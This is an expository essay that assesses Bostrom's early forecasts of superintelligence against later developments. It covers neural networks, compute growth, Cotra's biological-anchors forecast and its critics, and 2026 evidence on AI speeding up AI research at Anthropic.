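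*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* uses brain scans to compare 475 infants about two weeks old with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults, measuring which regions' activity rises and falls together at rest. In sighted adults, the visual areas are more closely linked to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which handles reasoning and planning, while in blind adults the reverse is true. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of the blind adults, and their primary visual cortex was somewhere in between. This suggests that the sighted pattern is not fully in place at birth and that seeing helps to produce it. But the study can't separate the effects of vision from ordinary maturation, and infants with more weeks of visual experience showed no more of the sighted pattern than the others.

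Bostrom needed the different areas of cortex to learn in much the same way, so that programmers would have only a few principles to copy. He didn't need every area to be capable of everything. Makin and Krakauer's account of the ferrets is compatible with that, because they quote Sur's team as suggesting that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input arrives. Their view is a bigger problem for the other half of his plan, the starting structure, because if inborn structure determines what each area can become, somebody has to find out what that structure is.

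Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, puts even more weight on it. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that animals are born with highly structured wiring, which lets them learn very fast, and that most of their behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. But the genome is far too small to list every connection, so it must contain compressed rules for growing them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or some 750 megabytes. Storing Bostrom's synapses would take 500 terabytes, more than 600,000 times as much.

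That ratio supports Bostrom's belief that the starting structure is not impossibly complicated. But the structure could still be hard to find, because even a short set of rules can take a very long search to discover, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

### What happened in 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition contest. The network had five guesses at which of a thousand categories each photograph belonged to. All five were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most researchers in computer vision and speech recognition had switched to networks of this kind.

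AlexNet learned by backpropagation. It had 60 million weights and about 650,000 neurons, more than a hundred times the "few thousand" for which Bostrom thought the method worked. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The contest supplied 1.2 million photographs that people had already labelled. The developers also used a simpler kind of unit, which passes on any positive sum unchanged, so the error signal faded much less on its way back through the eight layers.

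That dealt with the problem of scale, at least for anyone with enough data and computing power. But AlexNet still needed labels, and labelling everything a person knows would be as hopeless as typing it into Cyc. Language models avoid this problem. During most of its training, a language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. It has one output for each word or piece it might choose, and the text shows which one should have been higher and which ones lower. Ordinary writing therefore provides, without labelling, the detailed feedback that Bostrom had doubted anyone could provide in realistic situations.

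In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models since. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, all set by backpropagation. Developers now usually add a training stage that rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Bostrom guessed well here, because he had expected that learning by reward would have to supplement whatever other learning rule was used. But the error signals in that stage still travel by backpropagation.

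### How much came from the brain

Neuroscience contributed to AlexNet, but mostly long before Bostrom wrote. The idea of a unit that adds up weighted signals goes back to a simplified model of the neuron from 1943. In AlexNet's early layers, each unit responds to a small patch of the image, and many units detect the same feature in different places. This arrangement comes indirectly from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats around 1960. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on that plan in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one by backpropagation in 1989.

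So the fairest test of Bostrom's guess is what brain research added between 1997 and 2012, and little in AlexNet seems to have depended on research from those years. The new ingredients were faster chips, a large collection of labelled photographs, and better training methods. The transformer, which grew out of work on machine translation, is even further from biology. In *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Gardner, who has compared real and artificial networks for decades, calls the successful designs "effective but non-neuromorphic", meaning that they are not built like a brain. He thinks AI might still benefit if biologists discovered how the brain computes.

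Lately, AI research has helped neuroscience more than the reverse. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a review, reports that networks trained to recognise images or navigate develop units that respond much like cells in the brain areas for those tasks. Some neuroscientists take this as a hint that the brain uses a similar learning method, but the hint is fairly weak because two different methods can arrive at the same good solution.

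Real neurons, however, don't seem able to run backpropagation. In the small network above, the program needed the weight of A's connection to the output, 0.8, to calculate A's share of the error. In a brain, that weight would be stored in a synapse at the far end of A's output fibre, and signals normally travel along the fibre only towards the synapse. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can often learn even if the error returns through separate connections with fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually adapt to them. This removes one obstacle, but in later tests the method worked much less well than true backpropagation on difficult image tasks.

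In 2026 the brain's learning rules are still only partly known. Biologists have good evidence that synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells they join and its exact timing, and that the chemical dopamine carries something like the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. But they have no accepted account of how a synapse deep in the cortex gets useful information about its part in a distant success or failure. In 2000 Bostrom thought researchers were already uncovering the basic rules. They have since proposed many candidates but have not reached agreement, and they still argue about basic questions such as what the visual cortex does in a blind person.

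Bostrom's general preference for learning systems looks very good today. Many AI researchers had turned away from neural networks in the late 1990s, but he chose them over hand-coded knowledge because he saw, correctly, that nobody could ever type in enough. His specific prediction failed, because brain research did not supply the software by 2012 and turned out not to be needed for the breakthrough in neural networks. That breakthrough, AlexNet, came in 2012 by coincidence, and it could only label photographs, so the software for a human-level mind was still not available. The failure only slightly weakens his overall case, which allowed for other routes to the software, but it does show that a field's recent progress is a poor guide to when it will answer a particular question.

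### Is sensory input a trivial matter?

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom covered the third ingredient of his plan in three sentences, saying that video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed, "so this part is trivial". The journal *Futures* published the essay in 2003 with five commentaries. In one of them, Ellen Jenkins called this by far his most astounding claim. She thought it equated signal processing with human experience, which involves a culture, a society and the effects of emotion on how people perceive and think.

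In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom denied assuming this. He agreed that human experience is far richer than anything a computer of the time could take in. But people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal minds, especially if the disability dates from early childhood, and they do so with much less information than a machine could get from high-resolution video and stereo sound. A machine could even have senses that people lack, such as infrared vision. He concluded that input would not hold up progress.

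The example of a child who cannot see or hear answers an objection about the amount of input better than one about its meaning. Such a child still has a human brain, a body that gets hungry and hurt, and usually a family that goes to great lengths to communicate. The example shows that a human brain can manage with little sensory input, but not whether a machine without the brain's inborn structure could. Bostrom's reply depended on copying that structure. He likewise said that a machine modelled on the brain would have emotions to whatever extent they help people to think.

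Language models provided a test of this that neither of them had discussed. GPT-3 learned from text alone, with no camera, microphone or limbs, and could still answer questions, translate and write passable essays. In the 1997 draft, Bostrom had guessed that any one sensory channel would probably be enough, and text is narrower than any of those he had in mind. He also expected the machine to learn by acting on the world and seeing what happened, but GPT-3 learned almost entirely from a fixed collection of writing. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* calls most of the networks that scientists use to model the mind "disembodied passive consumers of data", a description that would fit GPT-3 well.

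Jenkins was still partly right, because culture mattered a great deal. She said that cameras and robotic limbs would not supply cultural and social knowledge, and the input that worked best was text rather than raw sensory data. Text is full of that knowledge because it records what people have seen, thought and felt. But the knowledge proved easy to supply in bulk once billions of people had put their writing online.

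Language models also train on far more text than a child hears. A child may hear about 100 million words by the early teens. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, a few thousand times as many, and by 2024 Meta was training its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. Zador's argument suggests that children need less partly because evolution has already prepared their wiring for learning. Developers never found out how to copy that wiring, and made up for it with more text and computing power.

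Text alone may not be enough for superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. His definition covers practically every field, and a machine that had only read about the world might fall short in some of them. Many newer models also train on images, sound and video, and robots need practice at moving, which reading can't replace. But a lack of cameras and microphones never held AI back, and in that narrower sense Bostrom was right to call them the easy part.

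## How much of the software problem can computing power solve?

The success of language models, which depended on large amounts of computing power, fits Bostrom's claim that slow hardware had caused AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. He compared the computers of that period with insects' brains and thought their programs were about as intelligent as insects. Moravec made the same argument, and his critics asked whether speed was all that AI had lacked.

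### Thirty years at one speed

General computer power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, yet Moravec found that AI programs were still running at about 1 MIPS at the end of that period. He explained that AI researchers' budgets per machine had fallen about as fast as the price of computing. In the mid-1960s, American defence funding prompted by the Soviet launch of Sputnik let them use machines that cost $10 million. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later.

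The freeze ended in about 1990, when 1 MIPS cost $1,000 and nobody needed to buy anything cheaper. Speeds then doubled every year, to 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs gained new abilities. At 10 MIPS, they could read printed text by using descriptions of letter shapes that programmers had written. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

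Chess programming escaped the freeze because companies such as IBM and Cray lent programmers their best machines for the publicity. The programs improved from hopeless in 1956 to world champion in 1997, through a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. Most other AI research had neither fast computers nor steady progress. But chess suits fast computers unusually well, because a program can find better moves simply by looking further ahead.

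Slow hardware is a good reason not to treat the early failures as proof that AI is impossible. Bostrom went further and wrote that "we know" what caused the stagnation and that the cause is gone. But a computer a hundred million times too slow would have failed with any software, so we can't tell from the failure whether researchers also lacked the right ideas.

### Short of speed or short of knowledge?

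Moravec's examples were chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition, which had all improved with faster computers. In March 1998, Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there depended on computing speed. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs needed more knowledge. If they were right, Moravec had shown only that faster computers help in fields limited by computing speed.

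Moravec replied that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three of AI's founders, had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most intelligence is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly. He granted that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but he thought computing power determined the pace of progress for the time being.

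Language models have since removed much of this disagreement. Hanson treated knowledge as separate from speed, which was reasonable when people entered facts by hand. A language model acquires its knowledge by processing text, so fast computers now help to solve a shortage of knowledge. In 1998, developers had neither the methods nor enough text for this.

Moravec tried to put numbers on the trade-off between researchers and machines. In his model, ten people with supercomputers could reach human level six years before a thousand people with ordinary computers. With smaller cuts, dismissing half the researchers gains one year and dismissing seven-eighths of them gains three. He did not favour the smallest team, because discoveries need luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

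Hanson answered that Moravec's model still lacked its most important parts: how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, and how people and machines combine to produce successful ones. He added that if a larger workforce never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware was cheap enough, then hire millions of people. That sounds absurd because discoveries build on earlier ones and take time however many people are at work, which Moravec's model had no term for.

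Moravec was also optimistic because evolution had, by his estimate, produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", so engineers should be able to find it by trial and error too. But each experiment was an animal's whole life, which could take a great deal of computing to simulate.

In April, Duch objected to the emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but little had come of the project. He called speed "just one necessary condition"; a suitable structure was another. He doubted that speed and memory would solve AI's classical problems, such as common sense, the representation of time and space, and the importance of having a body. He thought a suitable structure was fairly simple to find for chess, harder for Go, and harder still for everyday thinking.

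Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, whereas he thought the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, which Duch had already accepted, but not that it is enough. Whales have larger cortices than we do, which suggests that it isn't. Progress in computer Go later gave both men some support. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. It used far more computing power than any Go program of 1998, but it also used neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

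### Processing power and buggy software

Ellen Jenkins, who had objected to Bostrom's remarks about cameras and robotic arms, also accused him of treating intelligence as a matter of processing speed. Bostrom replied in 2003 that he used processing power only to estimate what hardware could reproduce human thinking, and that intelligence also depends on software. This fairly describes his brain estimates, but Jenkins's criticism fits his remark about insects better. That remark links matching an insect's processing speed to matching its intelligence, and he offered no measure of insect intelligence.

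Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, thought that anyone familiar with the failures of computer systems would soon lose their "fantasies" of ever-smarter machines. Bostrom took him to mean that software becomes so bulky and buggy that it cancels out the gains from faster computers. He replied that this applied at most to hand-written AI. A conventional program may stop altogether when an error occurs, but a brain works fairly well in most circumstances despite its unreliable parts, so a machine modelled on one should also tolerate errors.

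Bostrom was mostly right about this. The code that trains a language model is short compared with an operating system, and nobody writes the weights by hand. But nobody can find a mistake in learned software by reading through billions of weights, and a model's false output can be as fluent as its true output. Ravetz expected unreliability to stop progress. It did not, though it still limits what people can safely leave to these systems.

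In the same reply, Bostrom agreed that software seemed harder than hardware or sensory equipment. He had also written in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the time the software will take is "harder to analyse in a rigorous way". But one part of the software problem can be calculated, and he left it out.

### The cost of a childhood

Bostrom estimates the brain's computing power in operations per second, but a machine that has to learn also needs time. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 by the age of thirty, and one that performs 10^17 per second performs about 10^26. If a machine learns as a child does, it would need roughly that many operations to develop an adult mind from scratch.

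Bostrom's dates include no time for this childhood. A supercomputer that matched the brain's speed in 2004 and learned at a human pace would have finished a thirty-year education in 2034. A laboratory could shorten the wait by using a machine ten times faster. At Bostrom's growth rates, that machine would arrive three to five years later and finish the education in three years, for a total delay of six to eight years. But he wanted the machine to learn partly by dealing with human adults, who would still interact at human speed.

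Developers have since passed both totals. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word or piece of a word in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion words and pieces of words, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, three times the lower total. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, says leading models have taken more than 10^25 operations since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, five times the upper total.

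Larger training runs have probably followed, although developers now publish few details. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold altogether. Ten thousand times GPT-3's total is 3 × 10^27 operations, thirty times the upper figure for a human life.

None of these models matches a person at everything. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. According to *Our latest work*, none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on its general capability index.

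So a human lifetime's worth of operations does not guarantee human abilities, at least with current training methods. The brain estimates may still be high enough, since a child starts with wiring that evolution prepared and the lifetime total leaves evolution out. The models know far more than any one person and surpass most people at many tasks, so failing at some tasks that an ordinary employee manages doesn't show that they are worse than people overall. If abilities can come in such different proportions, no single amount of computing corresponds to "human level".

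GPT-3 also shows how much more computing power training can require than running. Running it takes about two operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations, for each piece of text. A computer just fast enough to produce ten pieces a second would have needed nearly 3,000 years to train it. With a computer 1,000 times as powerful, as Moravec had imagined for robot factories, training would still have taken almost three years. Finishing in a month would have required a computer more than 30,000 times as powerful.

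### Forecasting from training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar forecast based on training. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. In her model, enough computing power could largely produce the software, whereas Bostrom had relied on brain science for the software and used computing power only to estimate when the hardware would be ready.

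The anchors are several guesses about how much training is required. One is the lifetime calculation. The largest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10^40 operations. The central ones are based on how many examples a neural network that runs about as fast as the brain would need to learn from.

A rough version of the central calculation assumes a network that performs 10^16 operations per second and trains on 10^13 examples. If the network needs one second to process each example and find out how well it did, training takes 10^29 operations. If it has to act for a day before it can tell whether its plan worked, each example takes nearly 10^5 seconds and the total rises to about 10^34. Cotra called the time per example the horizon, and considered horizons from seconds to years. Even with a one-second horizon, training takes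 1,000 times as many operations as a human brain would perform in thirty years at Bostrom's upper estimate of its speed. The network performs a tenth as many operations per second as that brain, but it needs 10,000 times as many seconds of experience.

Cotra next projected how fast spending on AI would grow, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better methods would reduce the amount of computing required. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her forecast corrected the main omission in Bostrom's calculation, and its 50% date was about two decades later than his date.

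### Yudkowsky's attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has warned of its dangers for decades, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In this invented dialogue, he argues first with Moravec in 1988 and eventually with Open Philanthropy in 2020. Moravec had expected strong AI in about 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate at the time of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but strong AI did not arrive by 2010.

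Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on three quantities: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Anyone can plot the first on a graph, but the second is much harder to plot, and almost nobody has any idea what the third is. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, so the available computing power will exceed it at some point, but an estimate of the brain's computing power can't show when. He compares predicting the date from such an estimate to reasoning that since a brain uses about 20 watts, human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

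He also argues that someone with enough knowledge could build a human-level mind with less computing power than the brain uses. A neuron can perform perhaps 100 sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform billions. A fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because in some calculations each step needs the result of the one before. The argument is persuasive as a claim about what is possible, but we can't get a date from it because, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, nobody knows when people will have the necessary knowledge.

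Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from the recent past. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing required every two to three years, which would cut it about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Taken literally, this means that fifty times the computing power would have been enough to match the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006. Yudkowsky found that incredible, because networks with many layers hardly worked in 2006. His example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. The leading entry of 2007 averaged 107 different models, because nobody had a good way to get better predictions by putting that much computing into one larger model.

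This is a serious problem for the idea that hardware held AI back. A modern data centre would probably have been of little immediate use to an AI laboratory in 1998, because the researchers would first have had to find methods that improve with scale. They might have found them sooner with a data centre to experiment on, as Moravec would have expected.

Yudkowsky defends Moravec against the charge that he foolishly ignored the computing power needed for training. In 1988 a chess programmer wrote a search program and ran it, perhaps after some adjustments, and few people expected training to take thousands or millions of times as much computing as running the result. Yudkowsky expected in 1999 that an AI would learn while it was thinking, much as Bostrom did. But Moravec's factory supercomputers show that by 1998 people could at least imagine a separate training stage that needed much more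 computing.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, and most of them still descend from its design. Yudkowsky had suspected that a network of that design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and that guess has held up poorly. The comparison with 20 watts therefore goes too far. Computing power did not produce AI by itself, but once developers had networks that improved with scale, buying more computing power became a fairly dependable way to make them better.

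### An upper bound?

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. Cotra reasoned that once somebody can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. She did not assume that today's methods would produce it. On this reading, her calculation gives a "soft upper bound" on how long AI will take, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner.

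Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument and replied that such a bound holds only if the compute-heavy route works at all. Karnofsky thought that something not far from GPT's design probably would work, given enough computing and decades of further improvements. Their main disagreement was about deep learning rather than the brain. The evidence since 2021 favours Karnofsky, though nobody has yet done a training run as large as the central anchors require.

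Yudkowsky also complained that AI forecasts always seem to put strong AI about thirty years away, an observation he credited to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's median forecast fit this pattern almost exactly. Karnofsky considered the pattern much looser and noted that people who accepted her report's analysis had drawn very different conclusions, from 15 years or less to his own 40. He even thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive, since most people then would have said that such machines were nowhere in sight. That standard is generous, because a forecast can beat the conventional view and still be wrong by decades, but it is reasonable to judge Bostrom's paper partly by it.

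### Where Cotra's calculation went wrong

By 2026 forecasters mostly agreed that Cotra's median was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces the error mainly to an underestimate of how fast the effective computing power behind leading models would grow. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated model in 2023, had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, counting both hardware and better methods, but it grew 10.7-fold. Hardware alone grew 3.6-fold, and better methods added another factor of 3.0, where Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 1.3.

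Cotra had relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much training each needed to match AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow task with a clear score than towards transformative AI.

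Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold and is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra would still have been well below 3.0 if she had kept the original figure of 16 months, which means only a 1.7-fold improvement each year. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

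The choice of anchors mattered less than the argument about them suggested. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the dates barely change if one keeps only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. In 2025 John Crox put measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which moved its estimate from 2043 to 2030. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only about a year, but a wrong growth rate adds to the error every year.

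This partly answers Yudkowsky, because progress was regular enough to measure, and a better estimate of one rate would have brought the forecast much closer to current expectations. But nobody could have measured that rate for language models in 1998, and Cotra got it badly wrong even in 2020. Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters lack a graph of knowledge describes well where her model failed.

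### Separating hardware from methods

These measurements let us estimate how much of recent progress came from hardware. Yearly growth factors multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings, which add. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute and chip prices with the threefold yearly improvement in methods that Alexander reports.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the total |
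|---|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.6 | 15% |
| More spending, including longer training | 3.4-fold | 1.7 | 45% |
| Better methods | 3.0-fold | 1.6 | 41% |
| All three | 15-fold | 3.9 | 100% |

Computing power therefore accounts for about 60% of the growth and better methods for about 40%. With Alexander's lower figure for training compute, 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, methods account for 46%. The shares are rough, because the rates cover slightly different years and the rate for methods depends heavily on the task. The division is also somewhat artificial, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on large computers, and some methods are useful only on one.

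A change of method can also make extra computing more useful, which a steady yearly rate doesn't show. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times as large as the last, but GPT-5, released that summer, broke the pattern. Continuing it would have taken 10^27 operations for the main stage of training.

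Progress did not slow down, because developers had found another way to use computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's index of capability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Training compute had been growing quickly all along, so the faster improvement probably came mostly from the new method. But the method also uses much more computing power each time a model runs, so this improvement too depended on both hardware and ideas.

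Spending, the largest item in the table, is the hardest to extend far into the future. Part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the largest runs to reach that length in about 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth in compute.

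Bostrom projected only the first row of the table, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, which accounted for less than a sixth of the growth.

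## Would superintelligence soon follow human-level AI?

Bostrom expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI for four reasons: AI would help to improve AI, chips would get faster, funding would rise, and machines could copy skills from one another. He described these as following human-level AI, but AI research by AI, heavy spending and routine copying have all come before it. The dispute in 2026 is about how far they can go.

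### A human-level mind on faster chips

The argument from speed needs the fewest assumptions. Even if nobody improved the software any further, new chips would let the same program think faster. Bostrom supposed in 1998 that speed would double every 18 months. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom used a more cautious two years, so fourteen years contain seven doublings:

2^7 = 128

Such a machine would do a year's thinking in under three days and thirty years' thinking in about twelve weeks.

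That speedup alone would probably not make the machine a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in practically every field. Speed helps most with purely mental work, such as proving a theorem, and less with work that depends on slow physical processes, such as growing a cell culture. In conversation, the machine would have two minutes to consider its reply for every second the other person waited, but if it lacked tact it might still say the wrong thing. The same speedup would bring a machine that already equalled the best person in every field much closer to superintelligence. Bostrom claimed only that a few doublings would lead to weak superintelligence.

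He also assumed that hardware twice as powerful would run the same mind twice as fast. Most growth in computing power since 1997 has come from using more processors at once, which makes it easier to run a second copy of a mind than to speed up the first. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so its speed depends largely on how fast the chips can fetch its weights from memory. That rate has grown about 1.6-fold every two years, which gives a factor of 27 over fourteen years, compared with 128 for doubling every two years.

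### How much AI research AI already does

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the argument from feedback to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

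Anthropic has published the most data on how close its own work is to that. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

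One of the company's tests is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. It measures how much each new model can speed up a piece of AI training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. This is a case of AI improving the process that produces AI, but the task has a clear score that a program can check, unlike much of research.

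In September, Anthropic tried to measure the rest of the work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude investigate how staff carried out each kind. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

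By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. People and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy. The model rated its own contribution, so the figures may be biased, but a bias that stayed the same from February to August could hardly explain so large a rise.

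### From faster coding to faster progress

Code is only an input to research, and large gains in coding can lead to smaller gains in finished products. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Some of this shrinkage is arithmetic, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day writing code, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The day's work still takes 5.6 hours, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher would be at most twice as productive unless the other half also sped up. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, identifies human review of code as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

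The best evidence on the end result comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on models, including unreleased ones. They compared how fast the models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

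METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's own estimate in August, when, Benzinga (2026) reports, the company considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

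Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to look as if it was accelerating. However, METR took no payment for the work, and its staff had not expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speedup from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

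A change in training methods could also make progress look faster. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. It found no speedup on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But METR's earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival probably doesn't explain the later doubling.

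### Will the loop speed up or fade?

By 2000, Bostrom was less sure of the feedback argument. He wrote that AI research might reach diminishing returns once researchers had picked the "low-hanging fruits", and that there seemed to be no way to predict whether it would.

The answer depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than each further improvement adds to the work. Suppose researchers need a year to double the ability of their AI, and that AI twice as able makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. An endless series of such doublings would fit into four years, although a real laboratory would run short of chips or electricity long before completing it. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress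 slows down even though the AI keeps getting better.

Faster researchers also need computers for their experiments. If a laboratory's staff think five times as fast but have the same number of chips, they will spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. Estimates of how much this matters differ widely. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and suggested that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that, or roughly a 40-fold gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the researchers would be enough, and puts the figure at about eightfold in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

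The table extends each estimate on the assumption that progress grows as a fixed power of the researchers' speed.

| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast | Progress if researchers are 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 1.8-fold | 7.3-fold |
| AI Futures Project | 8-fold | 1.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Anthropic | 40-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |

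The estimates give fairly similar results at the speeds laboratories report today, so current data can hardly show which is more accurate. They differ much more for the fully automated laboratory that Bostrom's argument depends on. The Redwood Research author also doubts that Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive.

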